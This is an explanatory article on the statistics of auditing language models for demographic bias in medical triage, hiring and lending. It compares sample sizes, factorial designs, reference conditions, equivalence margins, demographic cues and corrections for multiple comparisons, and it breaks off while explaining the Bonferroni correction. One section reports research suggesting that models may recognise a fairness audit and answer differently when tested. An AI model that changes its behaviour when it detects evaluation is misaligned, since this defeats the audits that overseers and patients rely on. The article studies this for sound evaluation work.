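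The researchers turned men into women and women into men, then compared all the altered questions with all the originals. If the model were less accurate for women, the change would lower its score on questions originally about men and raise it on questions originally about women, and the two effects would tend to cancel. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because the comparison measures the effect of editing the text. A test for gender bias would have to compare every female version with its male counterpart.

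## Two emergency-care audits compared: 1.7 million responses and 960

Two audits of bias in emergency care from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York had different but compatible results. The larger one covered more than 1.7 million responses from nine models and found differences by race, income, housing and sexual orientation. The smaller one covered 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, and found no significant effect of race or gender, but it was too imprecise to rule out triage differences of the size that the larger one found.

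### A thousand cases in 32 versions

The larger audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models judged 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 patient backgrounds and identical clinical details. They decided on triage priority, further tests, treatment and mental health assessment. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those labelled low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models were more likely to send Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

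One answer per question, version and model comes to about 1.2 million responses, so the total of 1.7 million probably includes repeated runs.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, gives the size of many of the differences. It used 500 cases, each in 24 versions, including a control with no demographic label. Across the nine models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely than the control to get an urgent triage decision. Some individual models had larger differences. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, classified Black patients as urgent about 5 points more often. Differences in mental health assessment reached 32 points.

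*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the published differences persisted after corrections for multiple comparisons, and that LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. That comparison is doubtful, because the 2024 version reported an increase of about 32% over heterosexual patients and the control. A ratio of six or seven would make more sense as a comparison with how often physicians thought an assessment was needed, since they might very rarely think so for back pain or fever.

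The 2024 analysis compared each group with the control using independent-samples t-tests, and fitted a linear regression with group and model as predictors. Neither method took into account that every group had the same 500 cases, and ignoring this makes small effects harder to detect. Ignoring that nine models answered the same case can make the results look too precise, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel.

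Omar and colleagues planned their sample to detect much larger differences than they found in triage. They aimed to detect a Cohen's h of 0.2, which is a difference of about 10 percentage points when the decision rate is near 50%. They calculated that this required 252 cases per group and roughly doubled that to 500. The usual formula for independent samples gives 393 (252 is the answer for an h of 0.25), so 500 was still enough. Differences below two points reached significance only because the regression pooled the models, which gave 4,500 responses per group.

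Omar and colleagues also ranked the models by a bias score, the average absolute difference between each group and the control. Even an unbiased model scores above zero, because absolute values stop chance differences from cancelling out. With 500 cases and a noise floor of 8.7%, the figure for the primary model in the noise-floor study, an unbiased model would score about 1% on a yes-or-no question. The triage scores ranged from 0.7% to 2.3%, so the ranking may partly reflect how repeatable each model's answers were. Most of the mental health scores, which went up to 25%, are too high for that explanation. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for variation between runs.

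### Sixty vignettes under 16 conditions

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health tool in January 2026, days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with objective findings, such as laboratory results, and one without, which made 60 vignettes. The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, the combinations of four two-level factors:

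- race, Black or white
- gender, man or woman
- a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that the problem isn't serious, present or absent
- a barrier to care, such as limited insurance, present or absent

Five team members collected the answers through the website, starting a new conversation for each one. The tool had to choose one of four levels of care: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Physicians had agreed on one correct level for half the vignettes and two acceptable levels for the other half.

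The researchers tested race and gender on two outcomes. The first was undertriage, meaning advice less urgent than the correct level, on the 14 clear vignettes that required care within 48 hours or sooner. The second was a shift in the recommendation, on the 30 vignettes with two acceptable levels. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives these results:

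| Outcome and factor | White patients or men | Black patients or women | Difference, points | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage, race | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | +2.7 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Undertriage, gender | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | +2.7 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Shift, race | 23 of 240 | 17 of 240 | −2.5 | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Shift, gender | 18 of 240 | 22 of 240 | +1.7 | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

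The researchers checked the first two rows and confirmed that they are identical by coincidence. The full design has 480 responses for each race and 480 for each gender, but these tests used only 112 or 240 responses per group.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give an interval of about −8 to +14 points for the racial difference in undertriage, so Black patients might be undertriaged almost twice as often as white patients, or less than half as often. The interval includes the differences of 1.5 to 1.8 points in the larger audit and DeepSeek's 4.4-point gender gap in the *EQUITRIAGE* audit.

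The shift tests provide little evidence about who gets less urgent care. They count shifts in either direction, and 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the outcome is closer to a flip rate than to a signed difference. However, the tests could detect a large effect, since the misleading remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, a highly significant increase.

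The paper is inconsistent about what its race and gender results mean. The abstract warns that the intervals do not exclude clinically meaningful differences, but the discussion credits ChatGPT Health with resistance to demographic bias and suggests that it may have safeguards other models lack. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer calls the lack of effect notable. The researchers' reply is more careful than their discussion, attributing the wide interval for race to "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity".

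### One vignette behind the race difference

The entire 2.7-point race difference in undertriage comes from one vignette, about a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), which includes the patient's laboratory results. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in four of the eight Black versions and one of the eight white versions. Across the other 13 vignettes, it undertriaged 15 cases for each race.

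A four-to-one split is weak evidence even for this vignette. If race made no difference, five undertriaged responses among 16 would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time. Running the 16 prompts repeatedly could show whether the difference is real, but the researchers ran each only once.

The other vignettes had little room for a race effect. The tool undertriaged in 28 of 32 responses to the asthma scenario, and in only two of 160 responses across the ten vignettes that required care within 24 to 48 hours. The published counts imply that at most 11 of the 112 matched Black and white pairs were discordant. If 11 were discordant, with a net difference of three, the McNemar test would compare seven pairs with four. Detecting a 2.7-point difference at that discordance rate would take about 1,100 pairs, and more if the effect is concentrated in a few vignettes, as it was here.

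The researchers analyzed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression that gave each vignette its own baseline rate but assumed the same race effect in all of them. The model accounts for some cases being undertriaged more often than others, but not for the race effect varying between cases, so its intervals can be too narrow for conclusions about new cases.

A reviewer made a related objection, that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its answers. The objection holds for the accuracy figures. The headline finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies is based on 64 responses to only two scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it undertriaged none of 128 responses. Unchanged answers are still informative about demographic effects, since they show that race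 did not alter the decision on that vignette. But if a vignette is far from the model's decision threshold, the answer would stay the same even if race had shifted the threshold.

Clinical ambiguity also poorly predicts which vignettes are contested. The physicians accepted two levels for half of the vignettes, but the tool's recommendation shifted in only 40 of the 480 responses to those vignettes.

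### A third way to spend the budget

In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (*Journal of Vestibular Research*, 2026), Tessler, Omar and colleagues collected even more responses from far fewer cases. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about 100 synthetic cases of dizziness. Each case had a neutral version and 33 versions with demographic labels. The researchers ran every combination of model, question and version ten times, for a total of 2,040,000 responses.

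On any one question, each model therefore gave 1,000 responses per version. The 1,000-case audit has the same number if each of its models answered once per version, but its responses come from ten times as many cases. The table shows the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, for a yes-or-no decision in each of the three audits. It uses the variance formula from the previous section and assumes a noise floor of 8.7% and a standard deviation of 5 points in the true effect across vignettes.

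| Audit | Vignettes | Runs per vignette and group | One model | All models averaged | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, 2025 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Dizziness, 2026 | 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT Health, 2026 | 60 | 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The eight runs for ChatGPT Health are the eight combinations of the other three factors. Its figure of 4.2 points assumes the analysis uses all 60 vignettes as matched pairs, and rises to 8.7 points with only the 14 vignettes in the undertriage test. The 60 vignettes also come in pairs that share a clinical story, which reduces precision further.

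The averages are based on the assumption that a case with a large effect in one model also has a large effect in the others. If so, adding models works like adding runs, and only new cases would lower the figures in the last column.

In the 1,000-case audit, an average difference of 0.7 percentage points across nine models, or seven decisions in every 1,000, would be statistically significant, so a statistically significant difference there may not be clinically important.

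Extra cases may also add less information than the same number of independent cases would. For the 2024 version of the larger audit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases in batches of ten, and two physicians checked 200 of the 500. Cases are easy to produce this way, but those from one batch may resemble each other in wording or plot. If so, the auditor should treat each batch as a cluster.

In the dizziness audit, demographic labels affected mental health referrals most in diagnostically ambiguous cases and less when the vignettes gave clearer information. In the ambiguous cases, the models referred Black transgender women 12.2 points less often than the neutral patient (95% interval 10.3 to 14.0) and patients experiencing homelessness 7.7 points less often (5.9 to 9.5). The smaller effects included a 4.0-point increase in brain imaging recommendations for low-income patients (2.1 to 5.8).

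These results would remain significant even if the effects varied fairly widely between vignettes. With 100 vignettes, the 4-point imaging difference would lose significance only if the true effect had a standard deviation above about 20 points across vignettes. The estimates for ambiguous cases rest on fewer vignettes, but most of those differences are much larger.

The direction of the differences is harder to generalize. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit with 100 cases of digestive problems, 34 versions and ten models. It found *more* mental health referrals for Black transgender women (odds ratio 1.50, interval 1.23 to 1.84) and Black unhoused patients (1.63, interval 1.33 to 1.99). The two audits differ in illness, models and questions, and any of these could explain the reversal.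 Their intervals are narrow and lie entirely on opposite sides of no difference. Neither interval covers the uncertainty from choosing a different specialty, and repeating the same prompts would not reveal it.

### Factorial designs and interactions

The ChatGPT Health study used a *factorial design*, which combines every level of every factor. Each response helps estimate all the main effects, where a main effect is the average effect of one factor over all combinations of the others. The same 960 responses can be split into two groups of 480 by race, gender, misleading remark or barrier to care. Changing one factor at a time would have required 480 reference responses and another 480 for each of the four factors, or 2,400 in total, for comparisons of the same size.

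However, such a design averages the race effect over unusual conditions. Half of the patients had received misleading reassurance or a false alarm, and half faced a barrier to care. The effect of race may differ for ordinary messages.

The effect of race can also differ between men and women. The *interaction* is the effect of race among women minus its effect among men. Suppose that being Black raises undertriage by 5 points for women and 3 points for men. The main effect of race is the average, 4 points, and the interaction is 2 points, half as large.

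The interaction is harder to estimate because it compares four groups of 240 instead of two groups of 480. If a single response has standard deviation s, and the responses are independent, the standard errors are

main effect: s√(1/480 + 1/480) = 0.065s

interaction: s√(4/240) = 0.129s

The interaction's standard error is exactly twice the main effect's, so estimating both with the same precision requires four times the sample for the interaction. Detecting an effect half as large requires another factor of four. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) multiplies these two factors to get 16. The ChatGPT Health study would therefore need 960 vignettes instead of 60 to detect an interaction half the size of the main effect as reliably as it could detect the main effect.

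With the same sample, a study that has 80% power to detect a main effect has only about 11% power to detect an interaction half that size, because the main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the interaction is only 0.7 of its own standard errors from zero. The few significant interaction estimates are also misleading, because they must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the example, that is 5.6 points, when the true interaction is 2.

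The penalty depends on the size of the interaction. If race affected only women, by 8 points, the main effect would still be 4 points but the interaction would be 8, and the audit would have the same power for both. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a medical trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

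*most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) describes as a myth the claim in some guides that factorial designs have equal power for main effects and interactions. It traces the myth to a correct statement about regression coefficients. If the analyst codes each factor as −1 or +1, all the coefficients have the same standard error. But the main-effect coefficient is half the difference between two groups, while the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference between two effects. In the example, the coefficients are 2 and 0.5, so the interaction still needs 16 times the sample.

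An intersection, such as Black women, can differ greatly from the reference without any interaction. In the dizziness audit, the models' rate of mental health referrals was 9.1 points below the reference for Black patients experiencing homelessness and 7.7 points below it for patients experiencing homelessness whose race was not stated. The 1.4-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. To test for an interaction, the auditor would also have to subtract the effect of the label "Black" on its own.

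A full factorial design can cover many attributes, but it uses responses on versions of each case instead of on more cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, crossed sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. It describes 45,600 responses from 19 clinical cases, with 32 versions of each case and 25 runs of each version. Under the assumptions in the table above, an audit with 19 cases could not reliably detect an average difference below about 3 points, however many runs it used.

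### The reference condition

A difference between groups also depends on which version the auditor uses as the reference. The nine-model audit, the dizziness audit and the gastroenterology audit all used a version with no demographic label as the reference. A difference from that reference combines the effect of mentioning an attribute at all with the effect of the particular group.

Suppose a model recommends mental health assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients (the control), 30% of patients described as heterosexual and 45% of patients described as gay. The rate for gay patients is 25 percentage points above the control, but only 15 points above the rate for heterosexual patients. The other 10 points come from mentioning sexual orientation at all.

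Omar and colleagues' examples suggest that such mentions matter. They list five cases in which at least five of the nine models began to recommend a mental health assessment after a demographic label was added. In four of these, the label "heterosexual" also had this effect, including for a patient who had hurt their back lifting a box. The overall rate was still higher for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones, so the mention alone does not explain the whole difference.

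The unlabelled control helps a hospital decide whether to remove demographic details from its prompts. It's less useful for comparing how a model treats two groups, since the prompt assigns the patient to neither, and the model may fill in the missing details with its own assumptions about a typical patient. To measure a disparity between groups, the auditor needs a version that names the majority group.

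The prompts given to ChatGPT Health always stated "man" or "woman", but they mentioned race only when the patient was Black. The gender comparison therefore has two named groups. The study describes the patients whose race was not stated as white, but its race comparison measures the effect of adding the word "Black". A response to any mention of race could produce a difference in this comparison, or hide a difference between Black and white patients.

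The Chinese audit avoided this problem by naming both levels of each factor, such as Han and minority ethnicity. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) pairs a positive with a negative description for each of 32 patient characteristics. Both approaches add text to both versions. However, naming the majority can make a prompt less realistic if clinicians rarely write down that a patient is white or heterosexual. An audit that includes both an unlabelled version and a named majority group can report the effect of adding a label separately from the effect of which group it names.

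The label must also add no other information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit based on medical exam questions, added text that always described a 45-year-old, whatever the age in the original question. The paper therefore warns that its results do not isolate race or sex.

A shared control also creates a statistical problem, because if its answers happen to be unusually urgent in one run, every group looks undertreated by comparison. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 labelled versions of 500 cases with one unlabelled control when it retested GPT-5, so random variation in the control affects all 32 differences.

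When the model samples its answers, running the control more often than the other versions reduces run-to-run noise with relatively few extra responses. For a fixed set of vignettes, the most efficient number of control runs per run of each labelled version is the square root of the number of groups, or about six for 32 groups. Six control runs instead of one would reduce the run-to-run variance of every difference from the control by 42% and increase the total number of responses by only 15%.

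## An audit that planted known disparities to test itself

When an audit finds no significant difference, readers need to know which differences it could have found. The ChatGPT Health study could rule out very few. Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no significant differences, but they planted artificial disparities to see which ones their analysis would recover. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage.

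### A reversal between rating and ranking

The audit tested a result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which asked 14 models to judge requests for charitable aid. When the models rated one request at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14). When they ranked several requests side by side, Black names had no effect, and requests with Asian names ranked 0.067 positions below those with white names (0.017 to 0.116). The same models could therefore seem to favor minority applicants or to penalize them, depending on whether they rated requests or ranked them.

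Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles per domain from *AgentFairBench*: résumés, credit files and emergency presentations, none with demographic details. They combined each profile with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders, which made 480 versions per domain. The models answered in three formats:

- a priority rating from 1 to 5
- a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to escalate a patient to urgent care
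- a ranking of four applications, with ties allowed

The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each domain and format. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The primary test checked whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval could contain a reversal of the size Lukk published, so the primary test is largely inconclusive by itself.

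### Planted disparities as a positive control

Laboratories check a test by running it on a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance the test should detect. Drug regulators have a related idea, *assay sensitivity*, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a specified size. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a finding that two drugs are similar means little if the trial lacks assay sensitivity, because both drugs may have failed.

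Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the ranks.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, so the analysis does not erase a disparity. But the intervals for the two smallest disparities, which are the sizes in dispute, include zero. The width of the interval at 0.10 implies a standard error of about 0.074, so a true disparity of that size would be significant in only about a quarter of such audits. Planting each size many times and counting the significant results would have measured this detection rate directly.

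This control also checks only part of the audit. Detecting a disparity planted in the rankings shows that the statistical analysis can detect it, but not that the models registered the names. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well the models recognized race from them. Testing that step requires a prompt change known to alter the answers. Lukk's materials include such a change. Out of $10,000, the models gave $469 more to requests that blamed an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to those that blamed the person's own choice. Detecting an effect that large would still not show that an audit can detect a small one.

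Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. They estimated effects of +0.193 rating points for Black names and −0.064 positions for Asian names. Both estimates had the same signs as the originals, but both intervals included zero, so the rerun weakly supports the published effects and the audit's ability to detect them.

### What the result excludes in hiring and in triage

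The minimum detectable differences between Black and white applicants varied widely between formats and domains.

| Domain | Rating, points | Ranking, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251, or 0.074 with extra data |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

For their equivalence tests, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins in advance at Lukk's estimates of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. A difference of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place once in every 15 rankings.

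The first 150 sets of four résumés were too few to test the ranking margin, so the audit was expanded to 750. Across all 750, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions higher than white applicants. The 90% interval used for equivalence testing runs from about −0.036 to +0.052. Both ends are inside the margin of 0.067 positions, so the audit excludes a hiring difference that large. The interval limits any advantage for Black applicants to about 0.052 positions and any penalty against them to about 0.036.

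In triage, the standard error of the ranking difference was 0.083 positions. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard errors, or 0.137 positions, to each side of the estimate. That is twice the margin, so even an estimate of exactly zero would have failed the test. The lending interval extends 0.077 positions each way, which is also too wide for any estimate to pass. A ranking penalty of the published size therefore remains possible in both domains. If there is truly no difference in triage, an 80% chance of excluding that penalty would require a standard error of about 0.023. The standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 13 times as much data, or roughly 2,000 sets of patients instead of 150.

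The hiring result has limits. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. The test compares Black and white applicants, but the margin came from a penalty on Asian claimants. All 750 sets are rearrangements of the same 12 résumés. If the effect of a Black name varied between résumés with a standard deviation of more than about 0.08 positions, the uncertainty from having only 12 would extend the interval past the margin. Leaving out one profile at a time moved no main estimate by more than 0.02, but this is only mildly reassuring, because removing one of 12 values shifts the mean by just an eleventh of that value's distance from the mean.

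The yes-or-no decisions look more precise than they are. In hiring, the difference between Black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with a stated minimum detectable difference of 0.47 points. Each group had 600 decisions, and changing just one would produce almost exactly this estimate and standard error. Names probably changed almost no decisions because few of the 12 résumés were near any model's threshold, so the result is weak evidence about borderline applicants.

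### Choosing the margin

Using a published effect as the margin tests whether that effect also occurs elsewhere. It does not show that a smaller difference is harmless. The published estimate is also uncertain, and an overestimate makes the test too easy to pass.

The FDA deals with this uncertainty by starting from the cautious end of the confidence interval. When it evaluated a new clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, it used earlier trials in which the standard drug had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The agency judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should not lose more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, so it set the margin at 1.05 points.

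Applying the same steps to Lukk's rating result changes the conclusion about Vohra and Ravikiran's data. The table below lists the far end of the 90% interval for the difference between Black and white applicants in each domain.

| Margin, rating points | Hiring (0.084) | Lending (0.069) | Triage (0.018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090, the published estimate | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 0.05, its lower limit | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
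| 0.025, half the lower limit | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

The hiring and lending ratings favored Black applicants by 0.047 and 0.045 points, respectively, and both 95% intervals excluded zero before correction for multiple tests. The data support describing these differences either as equivalent to zero or as small but real. For the hiring ranking, the bound of 0.052 positions is about three times the lower limit of Lukk's interval, 0.017, so it is too large to meet that limit.

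An auditor can instead base the margin on the smallest change that matters to a patient. In their pain study, Young and Matthews used one point on a 0-to-10 severity scale. This approach makes sense for a score, where the difference may be a slight shift for everyone, but it works less well for a decision. A difference of one percentage point in urgent assignments means a different outcome for one patient in a hundred, so the margin has to reflect how many such patients a hospital would accept.

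Suppose an emergency department sees 25,000 women a year and the audit's vignettes resemble its arrivals. The next table shows, for each margin, the net number of women who would receive a less urgent level and the number of pairs an equivalence test needs. The pair counts are calculated with the formula from the worked design, using a discordance rate of 8.7% and no true difference.

| Margin, percentage points | Women affected per year | Pairs needed |
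|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 250 | 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 740,000 |

In the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, DeepSeek's gender gap in level 1 and 2 assignments was 2.4 points, with a 90% interval of about 1.8 to 3.0 at the widest. The model therefore passes an equivalence test at the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews had set, but fails one at 2 points. A gap the size of DeepSeek's would affect 600 women a year in this department.

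As the last row indicates, no audit of ordinary size can show that the model meets a hospital's standard if the hospital considers even 25 misassigned women too many. The auditor can then report the smallest margin the data support and let the hospital judge it. The auditor would also need to be open about any margin chosen after seeing the results, because almost any audit passes if the margin is wide enough.

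### Effects of position, visible comparisons and sampling

List order had the largest measured effect in the ranking data. The first of the four applications gained 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data cannot establish that the order effect is really larger. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also reports an order effect when a language model compares answers from two AI systems. A system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when it is shown first than when it is shown second.

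Position effects do not bias this audit because every group appears in every position equally often. If Black applicants instead came first in half of the sets and white applicants in none, position alone would produce a gap of about 0.055 positions, close to the margin of 0.067.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Lukk found that when aid requests differed only in the name, most models split the money equally almost every time, and the average gap between white and other claimants was $36 out of $10,000. When the requests also told different stories, which hid the comparison, the average gap rose to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit, but also notes that equal shares are the right answer to otherwise identical requests.

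Vohra and Ravikiran separated some of these possibilities by varying what differed within each set of four. Afterwards they showed each model its own request and asked what the request was for, once with a list of possible answers and once letting the model answer in its own words.

| What differs within the set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
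|---|---|---|---|
| Race of the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality of application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied applications that differed only in a hobby as consistently as those that differed only in race, so ties are not a special response to protected attributes. The models may still have tied applications because they recognized a test, since they described the hobby sets as fairness tests just as often. A ranking in which every application ties reveals no preference, and all the ranking results above come from sets whose applications varied in quality.

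The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When given a list of options, the models picked "fairness test" for 74% of sets in which all the names came from one group, leaving no demographic contrast to find. When they answered in their own words, they suggested it for only 5%, so the list must have prompted most of the 74%.

The triage audits in earlier sections send each version of a vignette to the model in a separate request, which avoids the problem of visible comparisons. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked about single applications, no model described them in its own words as fairness tests.

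A check on the wording of the instructions nearly produced a false finding. With one reworded rating prompt, the estimated gap between Black and white applicants was −0.32, an apparent reversal. To save requests, the check used only some combinations of résumé and name, and the rule for assigning names gave the two groups different résumés. The résumés with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of the rewording on shared résumés, it was −0.01. New data with the same number of names from each group on every résumé gave +0.01. An auditor who runs only part of a design therefore has to keep all the versions of each vignette together.

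### Names, labels and dialect

All of these results depend on names, and a different signal for the same group can lead to a different conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for health, salary or legal advice. The prompts signaled race through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with real users, or African American Vernacular English. The health questions described symptoms and asked whether to seek care.

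In GPT-5.2's health advice, the rate of "yes" answers for Black users ranged from 0.7% below the rate for white users to 7.7% above it, depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions and had intervals that did not overlap. This criterion is loose because one of the two cues can be almost exactly at parity. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018. A single cue's verdict differed from the majority verdict for its model and task in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

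One reason is that models do not always connect a cue with the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of users labelled as Black, but only 9.7% of those writing in dialect and between 8.6% and 35.6% of those with typically Black first names. The lowest figure for names came from the database that Vohra and Ravikiran also used, so their models may often have missed the signal. However, they also used surnames, and *AgentFairBench* reports that models recovered the intended race almost perfectly from full names. In the same check, names also signaled social class, so a name's effect is not purely an effect of race.

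A cue can also change a model's answers without the model identifying the user's group. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect disparities of any model. It may be responding to the wording itself, since dialect changes the wording of the whole request.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 10 million responses from seven models and found that highly explicit demographic cues tended to produce larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. Auditors sometimes assume the opposite, that explicit labels hide bias because developers train models to be careful about race and gender. Average answers in the study were strongly correlated across cues, but the choice of cue still changed which group differences appeared.

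How a prompt conveys a patient's social circumstances also matters in triage. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms, a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea, and varied the patient's circumstances. When the patient stated their insurance, job or housing, the emergency room referral rate varied by 50 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini and Claude clearly referred poorer patients more often. When the patient gave only a ZIP code, Gemini referred those from low-income areas 11.4 points more often, Claude showed no difference, and GPT's difference of 2.0 points was inconsistent across cities.

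An audit based only on ZIP codes would not have flagged Claude, but one based on stated circumstances would have. The two cues carry different information. Being uninsured can make follow-up care hard to get, which may justify sending a patient to the emergency room, whereas a ZIP code gives no definite information about the individual. Wong also used only one clinical case, so the effects may differ for other symptoms. For a hospital, the most relevant cues are those in its own prompts, such as a sex field, a full name or an address. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately.

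## A pain-treatment audit with 1,386 group comparisons

An auditor who tests several cues, models and patient groups will find some significant differences by chance. In their pain study of November 2026, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patient groups, using 24 configurations of 17 models. Twenty-five had a p-value below 0.05. None remained significant after correction across the whole study, but six did after correction within each configuration. In all six, the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or more opioids. Human clinicians in the United States show the opposite pattern, giving less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities.

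### Patients, vignettes and outcomes

The patients were in eight groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. White men were the reference, so each result consists of seven comparisons. The prompt indicated the patient's group through either an explicit label or a name.

Young and Matthews used a language model to help write six vignettes, including a broken thigh bone, a migraine and a sickle cell crisis. No clinician reviewed these six. The researchers took another 50 from Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases written by a clinical expert. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 on every vignette. They also chose a type of painkiller for each of the six new vignettes, and the researchers recorded whether it was a strong opioid. For the Q-Pain vignettes, the models decided whether to offer a particular opioid, and whether at a low or a high dose.

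All 24 configurations answered the six vignettes, which gives 24 × 2 cues × 2 outcomes × 7 groups, or 672 comparisons. Seventeen configurations also answered the Q-Pain vignettes, which have three outcomes and add 714 comparisons.

In a pilot, when the vignette included the patient's own pain rating, the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their responses. Because a copied number cannot reveal a disparity, Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

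### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

With seven independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Correction procedures reduce this risk by setting a stricter limit for each p-value. The table applies three of these procedures to seven invented p-values, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
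|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The *Bonferroni* procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the same limit to all of them. Only the first p-value passes.

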